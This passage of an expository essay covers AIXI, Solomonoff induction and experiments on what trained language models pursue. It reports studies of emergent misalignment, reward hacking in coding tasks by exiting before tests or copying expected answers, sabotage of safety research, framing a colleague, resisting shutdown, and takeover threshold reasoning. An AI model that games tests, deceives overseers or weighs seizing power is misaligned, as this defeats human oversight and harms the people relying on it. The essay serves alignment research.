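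Pretraining makes a network more likely to output the word that a person chose in the same situation. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, and thinks nothing in the human brain corresponds to it. People imitate those they admire and avoid imitating those they despise, but a pretrained network's imitation doesn't depend on a desire to imitate. He believes the network also acquires human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour it copies.

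A network trained to predict text could be polite even if it was never scored on politeness, because the helpful people in its training text were polite. It could learn a fear of death, or the traits that novels give to artificial minds, in the same way. Text about AI systems that scheme for reward might lead a network to expect such behaviour from anything called an AI. RL post-training starts with the characters the network learned from text and narrows the range by making some more likely than others.

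In an essay from late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also argues that it matters when a system acquires a concept. Natural selection could not have given humans motives aimed directly at inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of one's genes in later generations, because nobody had the concept until recently. A pretrained network already has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness when trainers begin to score it. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks that having the concept so early makes honesty more likely to become part of the system's motives.

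The obvious reply is Yudkowsky's comparison of the network to an actress, who can play an honest character without being honest herself. Supporters of the simulator view would answer that there is no performer behind the characters, only a rule for continuing them. Both accounts predict pleasant conversation, so observing it doesn't show which is right, and researchers have had to devise experiments on what models pursue under pressure.

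### A learned goal that differs from the training goal

AIXI's goal is a separate part of its equation, whereas a network stores its knowledge and its tendencies in the same set of weights. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed what happens when training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one used to score it. They called the task of matching the two goals "inner alignment".

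A robot might learn to deliver parcels to the post room in 1,000 buildings where the post room always has a blue door. Going to the post room and going to the blue door would earn the same reward every time, so in a new building where the boiler room has the blue door, the robot might skilfully make its way to the boiler room. More varied training would help. If the post room door were another colour in 1% of the buildings, a robot that sought blue doors would earn less reward in about ten of them. But however many buildings were used, training could not distinguish between goals that differ only in situations it never includes, such as one where nobody could stop the robot. A system that understood it was being trained might also behave as its trainers wanted so that they would not change its goal.

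A commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* complained that the AIXI model leaves out this problem, because it assumes AIXI has whatever goal the theorist gives it. Wyeth replied that AIXI has a rough counterpart. The mechanism that produces reward is part of AIXI's environment, so AIXI has to learn how it works. A bad hypothesis with too much initial weight could leave AIXI with a lasting false belief about what brings reward, and to an observer this would look much like a wrong goal. The resemblance is limited because AIXI would still be maximising expected reward, which the robot never did.

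Wyeth describes two ways a trained system could fail to pursue reward, apart from the possibility that a superintelligent system might reflect on its place in the world and stop caring about reward. Deployment might change or remove the mechanism that turns rewards into updates, so that whatever the system had been pursuing no longer made sense. Or the system might have pursued a proxy all along, which matched reward closely until something changed, perhaps only the date. He now takes this second possibility less seriously, because a network with one goal until the end of 2026 and another from 2027 would have generalised badly, and he asks why its abilities wouldn't break down on the same day.

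The reply works better against arbitrary switches than against simple proxies. "Go to the blue door" is at least as simple a rule as "go to the post room", and a robot that learned the wrong rule would still navigate just as well. All the training buildings tested whether the robot could avoid walls, but none tested which of the two goals it had.

### Three meanings of "alien"

People who call trained networks alien may mean that the networks have unfamiliar concepts, pursue unfamiliar goals, or behave strangely in situations unlike their training. A system could be alien in one of these ways but not the others.

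AIXI need not use any human concepts, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. This is why Soares could not locate the diamond in them. A network trained on text, by contrast, learns from writers who used human concepts. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find such concepts when they look inside networks, though he warns of strong selection effects in this evidence. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the resemblance will be incomplete, since a network that could predict experimental results better than any scientist might well use concepts that no author in its training data had.

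AIXI maximises the sum of a numerical reward, a goal that is completely known but foreign to human life. A trained network's goals, if it has any, are probably more familiar, but nobody can determine them by inspecting its weights. Carlsmith observed that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for understandable reasons, such as finishing the task or preventing harm. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, but added that this could change quickly.

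AIXI's formula covers every possible history, so it has no training range to go beyond. Training constrains a network only on the examples it includes, and the network's behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises. This can go wrong in image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture so that a classifier mislabels it when no person would, though classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses. Language models can also be odd. Carlsmith got a "fairly creepy" impression of a strange mind from the written reasoning that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in their work on scheming.

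He also warns against judging how alien a network is by the mechanism behind its behaviour. Relying on a tangle of rules of thumb doesn't make a network alien, because human behaviour comes from one too. Safety depends on whether the system as a whole behaves catastrophically in the situations it actually meets.

### How human-like safe motives must be

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will give AI systems a complex mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would create a world with almost nothing that people value. Carlsmith accepts that this would happen with a system that optimised slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard, but he doesn't think anyone needs to build such a system. In his view, the aim should be systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and their motives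 can be imperfect, even quite alien, without causing disaster.

His argument depends on the difference between judging outcomes and judging actions. A system with a rule against lying checks whether the sentence it is about to produce is a lie. It won't lie now even if it foresees that this will lead it to tell five lies later, whereas a system that minimised the total number of lies would tell one to prevent five. Similarly, a system that follows the present instruction accepts being shut down when told to, even though it will then follow no later instructions. AIXI has no such rules. A designer could only lower its reward for lying, and AIXI would weigh that loss against the reward the lie might gain.

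Carlsmith also argues that a system with a little ambition would attempt a takeover only if that ambition outweighed its aversion to the means and to the results of failure. For example, if success is worth 10 to the system and a failed attempt costs it 100, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 91%. An aversion of 5 to the act itself raises the threshold to about 95%. So security measures that keep the chance of success below the threshold would protect people even from a system with some desire for power. They would not protect people from a system so capable that it was certain to succeed, since its gain of 10 would exceed its aversion of 5. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume this case, in which the usual argument predicts that even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over.

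Carlsmith acknowledges that companies will want some systems to pursue results over years, and that this gives those systems a reason to get around any rule that hinders them. For example, a system that must not lie may find a way to deceive people without saying anything false. Strange motives also make it harder to predict where a rule will stop working. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives, and hopes that people can first use less capable systems to find a better arrangement.

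Part of his optimism comes from how well present systems generalise. He argues that people who treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat the many cases where nothing goes wrong as evidence that it is easier. This evidence would be weaker if the good behaviour came from something that later systems will lack.

### Byrnes on imitation and its replacement

Byrnes believes this. He agrees that today's models seem fairly nice and that this is evidence about those models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that any system that achieves impressive things must have some way of finding the right actions, and that only two ways work in practice: imitating people and consequentialism, by which he means searching for actions that bring about a desired result.

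A search of this kind will use harmful means if they score well, unless someone prevents it. If the objective rewards a person's happiness, forcibly drugging the person may score well. If the penalty for lying applies only when someone notices, the system learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes points to researchers who built reinforcement-learning agents in the 2010s and regularly saw them exploit loopholes in their objectives.

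*Foom & Doom 2* estimates that imitation accounts for about 99% of a language model's competence, and supports this with a partly invented example of a difficult proof. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, RL on human or AI ratings to 1%, and RL with automatically checked answers to 30%. Measured in bits, pretraining provides about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%. Measuring in bits favours the paper's conclusion, because most of the 156 bits come from separating sensible text from gibberish. On the same figures, the two RL stages together make success 300 times more likely, which is what matters to someone who wants the proof.

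Byrnes expects each stage of training to affect a model's character differently. Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of its behaviour is reliably nice, 10% is nice only until betrayal becomes worthwhile, and 30% is incoherent or bad-tempered. Training on ratings removes that 30%. Raters can't tell the two kinds of nice behaviour apart, so both grow in proportion, to about 86% and 14%. Training on checked results then selects for success by any means, and Byrnes thinks this enlarges the treacherous share. He cites users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

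Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to be enough for superintelligence. Humans invented language, science and industry without any outside source of training data, and he asks whether millions of language models could do the same if sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that errors would accumulate if that method didn't depend on results, and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries if it did. He thinks language models as they were in early 2026 couldn't match what humans did, and expects superintelligence to come from a different design, closer to a brain and driven by reinforcement learning. But he thinks language models modified to go far beyond human knowledge would also have to draw on consequentialism.

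A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of humans would also imitate how they invent things, so if the models in the box failed, it would be because they didn't imitate humans well enough. Human inventors also care about results, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, and a model might acquire both traits from human text. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would work for a subject missing from its training data. The commenter also thought the growing share of RL in training should make Byrnes less certain that models owe their abilities to pretraining. This is a fair criticism of his 99% figure, but he also fears a larger role for RL.

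### Whether reinforcement preserves human-like values

If RL strengthens the dispositions that led to reward, as Turner's account holds, then a network that begins with human-like dispositions may keep them as it becomes more capable. People also learn through reinforcement, and most of them come to care about friends, dogs and their work more than about the reward signals in their brains. Trainers have advantages over evolution, since they choose the data and can directly penalise specific behaviour they don't want. Optimists add that alignment methods have mostly carried over from one generation of models to the next, so they see no reason to expect these methods to fail suddenly.

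Byrnes draws a different lesson from human beings. He argues that people are kind because evolution gave them social instincts, which make kindness and fitting in rewarding in themselves, and not merely because they learn by reinforcement. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that does what these instincts do. The human example is therefore reassuring only if pretraining has the same effect on networks and later training doesn't undo it. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), Byrnes has objections to both camps but still sees good reasons to expect a ruthless and scheming superintelligence unless someone invents much better techniques.

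The disagreement is partly about how much each round of training on checked results would make treacherous behaviour more or less common, which nobody has measured. In the example above, reliably nice behaviour outweighed the treacherous kind by six to one before this training began. If each round makes treacherous behaviour 20% more common relative to the rest, the two are about equal after ten rounds. If the checks are good enough to catch cheating, and each round makes treacherous behaviour 20% less common instead, its share falls below 2% over the same ten rounds. The optimists expect trainers to get close to the lower figure. Byrnes accepts that better checks would help but doubts that they could remove the problem entirely, because a system that cheats only when it can get away with it will behave well whenever a check would catch it.

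## Experiments that approximate the ideal predictor and planner

Testing whether trained systems can predict and plan as AIXI would is easier than testing whether they have AIXI's motives. Some researchers have built small versions of AIXI that a computer can run. Others have checked how closely neural networks match Solomonoff's predictor.

### A version of AIXI that runs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and two colleagues described an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. Like AIXI, it averages over weighted hypotheses and looks for the plan with the highest expected reward, but it considers far fewer hypotheses and plans.

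Its hypotheses are context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. It may use no past bits, only the previous bit, or more bits in some contexts than in others, up to a maximum depth. For each context it distinguishes, the tree counts the zeros and ones that have followed. If there have been $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a 1 with probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. Context tree weighting, the CTW in the name, averages over every tree up to the maximum depth and gives larger trees less weight. With a maximum depth of 6 there are about 210 billion trees, but they share so many parts that a computer can update the average by changing seven nodes per bit.

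With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, one that predicts without using the previous bit and one that uses it. Suppose they start with equal weight and the data alternate between 0 and 1. After eight predictions, the first tree has given the sequence a probability of about 0.0011 and the second about 0.075. The second now has 98.6% of the weight, and the weighted average of their predictions gives the correct next bit a probability of about 0.89.

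Exact planning is impractical even in small games. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, there are $64^{10}$ possible courses of events over ten cycles, more than a billion billion. MC-AIXI-CTW samples some of them instead. It simulates an action, draws a percept using the context trees' probabilities, and continues to the horizon. It does this hundreds or thousands of times before each real move. Whenever a simulation returns to a history it has reached before, the program picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

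$$\text{average reward after } a \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $N$ counts the visits to that history, $n_a$ counts how often the program chose $a$ there, and $C$ is a constant. The second term directs some simulations to neglected actions.

Veness and colleagues tried the agent on small mazes, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and a simplified form of poker. In another test, the agent could listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. It started without the rules of any game, and after thousands to millions of cycles it played the small games optimally or almost optimally. In the hardest test, a version of Pac-Man that showed the agent only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls and look for food but fell well short of good play.

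Context trees are much of the reason the method did not scale. Suppose a reward depends on whether the last 20 bits contain an even number of ones. A program of a few lines can express this rule, but a context tree needs a separate branch for each of the $2^{20}$ possible contexts, about a million, and has to learn each one from experience. Context trees also can't use bits further back than their depth. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 bits, so a tree 100 bits deep can't use anything from the previous image.

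*Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) reports a new implementation of MC-AIXI-CTW that runs 70 to 140 times faster than an older Python version and 1.4 to 3 times faster than one in C++. The faster code doesn't change what a context tree can express, and the agent's rewards were no better. In 18 comparisons, it earned more than both older versions five times, less than both six times, and an amount in between seven times. Noah's version of AIQI, Kim and Lee's agent without a world model, ran another 5 to 10 times faster. These are the developer's own measurements on a laptop processor. The software also lets users replace the context trees with other predictors, including a neural language model.

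### Compression of images and sound

Neural networks can represent far more patterns than context trees can. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, provided the first widely cited evidence that language models also predict data other than text well.

Any predictor can serve as a compressor. Arithmetic coding stores an item in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the predictor gave it probability $p$, so the size of the compressed file is the predictor's log loss. Delétang and colleagues did this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters that had learned mainly from text. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, which is designed for audio. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed, so it must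 have found the regularities in the images and sound from the context it was given.

These percentages leave out the size of the network, which anyone would need to recover the data. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each data set was about one gigabyte. Solomonoff induction gives less weight to longer hypotheses, counting their full length, so by that standard Chinchilla would be a very poor explanation of a gigabyte of photographs. If the network is already in the predictor's store of background data, as in the version of the theory by Ebtekar and colleagues, the hypothesis can include a short reference to it instead of the whole network.

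Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that compression is a weak test. Ordinary compressors exploit repetition and uneven frequencies, and any good predictor will do the same. Solomonoff induction differs in how it handles data with a short program but no visible statistical pattern, such as the digits of $\pi$. Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that ordinary methods compress equally well but whose programs differ in length. Their objection is right, because the Chinchilla result shows only that a text-trained network can adapt to very different data, not that it weights hypotheses by program length.

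### Training on the output of random programs

A more direct approach is to train a network on the kind of data that Solomonoff's prior describes. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, did this at Google DeepMind in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a very simple programming language, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the output.

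Training of this kind can make a network behave as if it were weighing hypotheses. Suppose half of the programs print only zeros and the other half print fair coin flips. After three zeros, the first kind is eight times as likely as the second, so the next symbol is a zero with probability $8/9 + 1/9 \times 1/2$, or about 0.944. The training data doesn't include which kind of program produced each sequence. But about 94.4% of the sequences that begin with three zeros continue with another zero, so the network minimises its log loss by giving a zero that probability.

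When random programs generate the data, the same argument leads to Solomonoff's prior, or to a version of it with limits on program length, running time and output. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove convergence for unlimited data, assuming that the network can represent the answer and that training finds it. They call this assumption unrealistic. They also prove that, under mild conditions, sampling some programs more often than others still gives a universal predictor. In their programming language, doing so raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold.

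Calculating the exact answer for random programs is infeasible, so the clearest check used simpler data. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. They tested networks on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, using trees up to 24 levels deep. The largest transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matched the optimal predictor, as did the largest LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time. Neither type had been programmed with the weighting method. The LSTMs also handled sequences four times as long.

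Larger networks were better at predicting the output of random programs, and large transformers trained on this data also did well on other tasks. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can produce a good approximation to a Bayesian mixture when the training data come from that mixture. It doesn't show whether training on human text has the same effect, since people don't write by running random programs.

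### Learning which programs to run

Most random programs produce dull output, so in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train one network, the generator, to write programs that are useful to another, the learner. Both start with random parameters. In each round, the generator writes programs, a simple universal machine runs them, and the learner takes a training step on the output.

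The generator is itself a reinforcement-learning system. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by mixing in random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They settled on a reward that compares the direction in which a new sequence would change the learner's parameters with the direction in which those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. Sequences the learner has mastered cause almost no change, and random ones cause changes unrelated to its past progress, so both should earn little.

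A KL penalty keeps the generator close to a starting distribution that favours short programs, as Solomonoff's prior does. Each extra instruction makes a program 19 times less likely under this distribution. The generator still found interesting programs much sooner than random sampling would. By round 512 it had written programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these in 164 million programs drawn from the fixed starting distribution.

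The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily as training used more computation. The loss followed the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $E$ is the level at which the loss would finally settle, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The values of $\alpha$ were similar to those for networks trained directly on such data. However, two curves with the same $\alpha$ can settle at very different levels, and Cowsik and colleagues expect self-play to settle higher. A network can learn from random programs that sequences repeat or have nested parts, but it can't learn who won a particular election. They call the first kind of knowledge universal structure and the second contingent information.

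The learner also learned new tasks from examples in its context. It became almost perfect at reversing strings and at looking up pairs it had seen earlier. On addition, it first predicted common bytes, then switched to copying, and after several mistakes its predictions became less confident. It got the lower half of each answer right after about four examples, and the upper half as well after eight.

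Networks of the same kind trained on the fixed distribution improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples, so the universal prior is a poor source of training data for a small network. Training on artificial grammars, a method designed for language, gave better results than self-play on text and code but worse results on images and sound.

The networks in this small study had fewer than 25 million parameters and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time. Cowsik and colleagues chose training settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA, so natural data had some influence on the result.

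### Whether networks prefer simple functions

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain either result. As in their puzzle with 19 numbers, the examples alone don't determine what comes next, so a network that predicts new sequences well must already favour some functions over others through its design or training method.

They argue that generalisation depends on which functions training tends to find among those that fit the data. They don't accept the common explanation that neural networks can approximate any function, because histograms can too, and nobody expects a histogram to generalise like a language model.

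A preference for simplicity could arise because more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each either 0 or 1. If a function requires particular values for 10 of them and the other 90 don't matter, a fraction $2^{-10}$ of all settings produces it. If it requires particular values for 30, the fraction is $2^{-30}$. These fractions have the same form as Solomonoff's weights. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 for wide networks of a basic kind. Functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the parameter space. This would help to explain why networks generalised well in experiments where researchers drew parameters at random until the network fitted the data.

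A narrow network is not the same as a short program, however. A few lines of code can add numbers of any length by repeating one step for each digit, while a network without loops needs more parts as the numbers get longer. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can repeat operations, which brings it closer to a general-purpose computer. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the preference extends to all short programs or what it means for the training methods people use. They also cite work by Arthur Jacot that, under certain assumptions, links the size of a network's parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary training keeps that measure of the parameters small.

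### Language models tested against a list of programs

Zenil and colleagues deny that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Their theoretical argument is that a network minimises log loss by matching the distribution of its training data, and nothing in the formula for this loss lists programs or gives shorter ones more weight. This is correct, but it leaves open what the data and the architecture contribute. In the random-program experiments, which used the same loss, the preference for short programs came from the data. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and they don't claim that a network could never learn to list programs and give shorter ones more weight.

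They also discuss a construction by Wan and Mei that supports the opposite view. A trained model and a compressed copy of a text together form a program that prints the text. As the model's loss falls, the compressed copy gets shorter, so this program contributes more to the text's universal prior. But a larger contribution from one family of programs doesn't show that the model's predictions match those of the mixture of all programs.

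To test models, Zenil and colleagues defined a class of 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. A program that repeats one digit takes 3.58 bits to describe, and the most complicated take 20.43 bits. Weighting programs by description length makes the simplest about 117,000 times as probable as the most complicated. These weights give the test a definite standard. This matters because, as Sterkenburg objected, almost any method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction if the universal machine can be chosen afterwards.

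Zenil and colleagues gave 26 open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of 24 digits. They mainly compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that includes KT with weight 0.10 can never fall more than $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits behind it. Every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model fell 4.5 bits behind KT, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits.

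Missing the 3.32-bit limit is only weak evidence that a model fails to approximate Solomonoff induction, because the limit comes from the choice of 0.10 as KT's weight. Solomonoff's own bound allows a gap as large as the length of KT's program. A gap that keeps growing would be stronger evidence, so Zenil and colleagues extended the test to 256 digits for six of the models. In three, the gap levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave KT a small weight. In the other three, it was still growing. No finite test can show that a gap will grow forever, but growth that continues for 256 digits counts against those three models.

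Zenil and colleagues also trained a network on samples from their class of programs, and it did 112 bits worse than KT. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is no reason to expect a network that learned the class well to predict random digits well. Every program in the class follows a fixed rule, so an exact mixture of them would give most random sequences a probability of zero and incur infinite loss on them. The reference mixture avoids this only because Zenil and colleagues added KT to it.

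Other measurements depended on how the digits were presented. Zenil and colleagues ignored the probability that models gave to anything other than the three digits, which was up to 83% for one model. They also measured how far each model's losses reflected the length of the programs, on a scale where 0 matches the weighted mixture and 1 matches KT. As models got larger, this measure fell from 1.42 to 0.08 in one family and rose from 0.70 to 1.63 in another. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the fall in the first family. They conclude that the test does not establish an effect of size in either direction, and they limit their claims to models that read digits in this format.

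The largest model they tested was far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They suggest that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are no longer purely statistical language models, because their developers have added methods that build and test explicit rules. If so, good results from those systems wouldn't contradict the paper's thesis, but we could learn little about those systems from its measurements.

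In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zenil and colleagues showed several predictors the first 16 bits of a sequence and asked for the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits alone got 54% right. A predictor that averaged equally over all the rules that fit those bits, from a list of 11,250, got 75%, and one that favoured rules with short programs got 65%. The last two had a large advantage because the list always included the correct rule. Since equal weighting did better than favouring short programs, the result is stronger evidence for the value of having the right hypotheses than for preferring simple ones.

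### Learning by acting

Another experiment by Zenil and colleagues shows how much a learner can gain by choosing what it observes. A program began with eight bits of a sequence and added one more in each of 14 rounds. When it filled in the bits with its own predictions, it found the correct rule for only 2% of the sequences. When it received the true bit at a random position, it found the rule for 87.5% of them. When it chose the position itself, picking the one where its leading hypotheses disagreed most, it found the rule for every sequence, after five rounds on average.

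ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this kind of learning in a setting much closer to Hutter's. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

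Six months after the score of 0.5%, it was no longer tenable to claim in general that text-trained networks could imitate what people had written but couldn't learn in a new environment. The 0.5% score had looked like strong evidence for that claim. The scores don't show how the models improved, or whether they weigh hypotheses or plan as AIXI does. Developers can train models on similar games, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the type of puzzle rather than from a better general method of learning.

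On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its context. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report, gives both results but compares models using the standard harness. Since the model was the same, outside software could supply much of what it still lacked on the standard harness. A network has limited room for its history, so something has to select what to keep, whereas AIXI's formula always uses the complete history.

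### Where networks need more data

The weighted mixture over Zenil's 177,591 programs loses at most about 20 bits in total on a sequence from any of them, however long the sequence is. Random guessing among three digits loses that much in 13 digits. No trained network has such a guarantee, and networks usually need a lot of data before they can learn quickly from a few examples. Cowsik and colleagues allowed about 34 billion training tokens for learners with fewer than 25 million parameters.

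Once trained, their learner needed much less data. It learned addition from eight examples, whose answers contain 64 bits in total. An ideal predictor might need about as many bits if its shortest program for the task were around 64 bits long. Most of the data had therefore gone into learning how to learn. The ideal predictor needs no data for that, because it can search through programs with unlimited computation. Self-play narrows this gap by using computation to produce training data.

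It can't supply facts about a particular environment, which AIXI would also have to discover by acting. When a task exceeds a language model's context, the model may have to relearn facts, or its developers may have to train it further.

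## Laboratory tests of what trained models pursue

A high score in an unfamiliar game shows that a model can work towards a goal, but not what it would do if its instructions, its training and its developers' wishes conflicted. Since 2025 researchers have set up such conflicts, and their results can be compared with two simple accounts of how trained systems behave.

The ideal-agent model treats a trained system as a rough version of AIXI. The system has one goal, usually reward, and its behaviour changes only when a different action would serve that goal better. The human-character model starts from the simulator view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed a version of the human-character model, the persona selection model, in 2026. As *R²A* (2026) summarises it, pretraining enables a network to simulate many personas, and post-training and the conversation shape the one it expresses. Behaviour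 then changes when something changes the kind of character the network portrays.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a few thousand answers to programming questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, here with the same log loss as in pretraining. In the examples, the assistant wrote code with security holes without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on a comparison set, in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, showed no such effect on the original tests.

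The ideal-agent model gives no reason to expect this, because the training involved no reward and an agent with a fixed goal would only have learned how to write bad code. The human-character model predicts both results, because someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, while a teacher who writes bad code on request probably isn't.

A less anthropomorphic explanation is that the training strengthens a general tendency towards harmful answers, without any character behind it. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the effect appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest adjustment of its kind, is enough to cause it. The affected models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, which would be odd for a thoroughly malicious character. Zhang, Weckauff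 and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the training damaged answers to some questions more than others. A network's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions would later draw bad answers. This suggests that the training brings out something already present in the network, which could be either a character or a looser set of associations.

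Later experiments make a single malicious character unlikely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked them the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive in ways the developers would not want. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the way text is written in code, the rates rose to 25% and 43%. With only 20% insecure code, they were still 22% and 31%.

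Another of their data sets consisted of recipes, in which only the fish recipes contained poison. After training on a set with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", different characters for different contexts. This idea preserves the human-character model but makes it harder to test. If a few words about fish can call up a new character, almost any pattern of behaviour will fit some collection of characters. The human-character model makes definite predictions only when researchers can say in advance which character a prompt should call up.

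### Cheating with and without permission

A November 2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid looked for the same spread of misbehaviour after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on coding tasks, taken from real production training, where cheating was possible. Models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Several remedies helped. The most reliable, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The model then cheated as before, but the wider misconduct did not appear.

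Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions failed. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code, and the prompt hinted at both methods. In the inoculated runs, the prompt also stated that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. For comparison, they also trained some models on a version of the tasks without the loopholes.

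They then scored each model for misconduct on ten measures. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a trading firm that would expand its AI programme if another human manager broke the rules, and the model could invent a violation. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored higher on average than before, while those that had learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

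Permission doesn't change the reward for cheating, so on the ideal-agent model both groups should have learned the same way to get reward and treated the trading firm alike. On the human-character model, permission changes what cheating implies about the character of whoever does it, much as the educational setting did for insecure code. The result favours the human-character model more clearly than the original spread of misconduct does, because an agent seeking reward or influence might also frame a colleague.

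However, permitting the misconduct may only tie it to a particular prompt. In Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, inoculated models behaved well on ordinary questions, but the inoculation prompt triggered misaligned answers, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The effect weakened but did not disappear when a model trained on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, or on examples that included written reasoning. Jose and Stastny report that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the technique in the models it tested.

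Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as articles describing how reward hacking helps developers find flaws in their tests, and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning began. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet these models ended up worse than those trained without the documents, whereas learning to cheat should have done no further harm if the model's professed opinions had determined its character. Scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores.

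Neither model predicted this. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, although favourably worded, strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. In support of this, they found that documents could create a new link. When a set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, models that had learned to cheat reasoned that way about ethics more often. The experiments used one model and relatively little text, so a larger effort might break the old link. But they show that a model's stated opinion of a behaviour can be a poor guide to how learning that behaviour will change the model.

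### Changing what a model expects its grader to want

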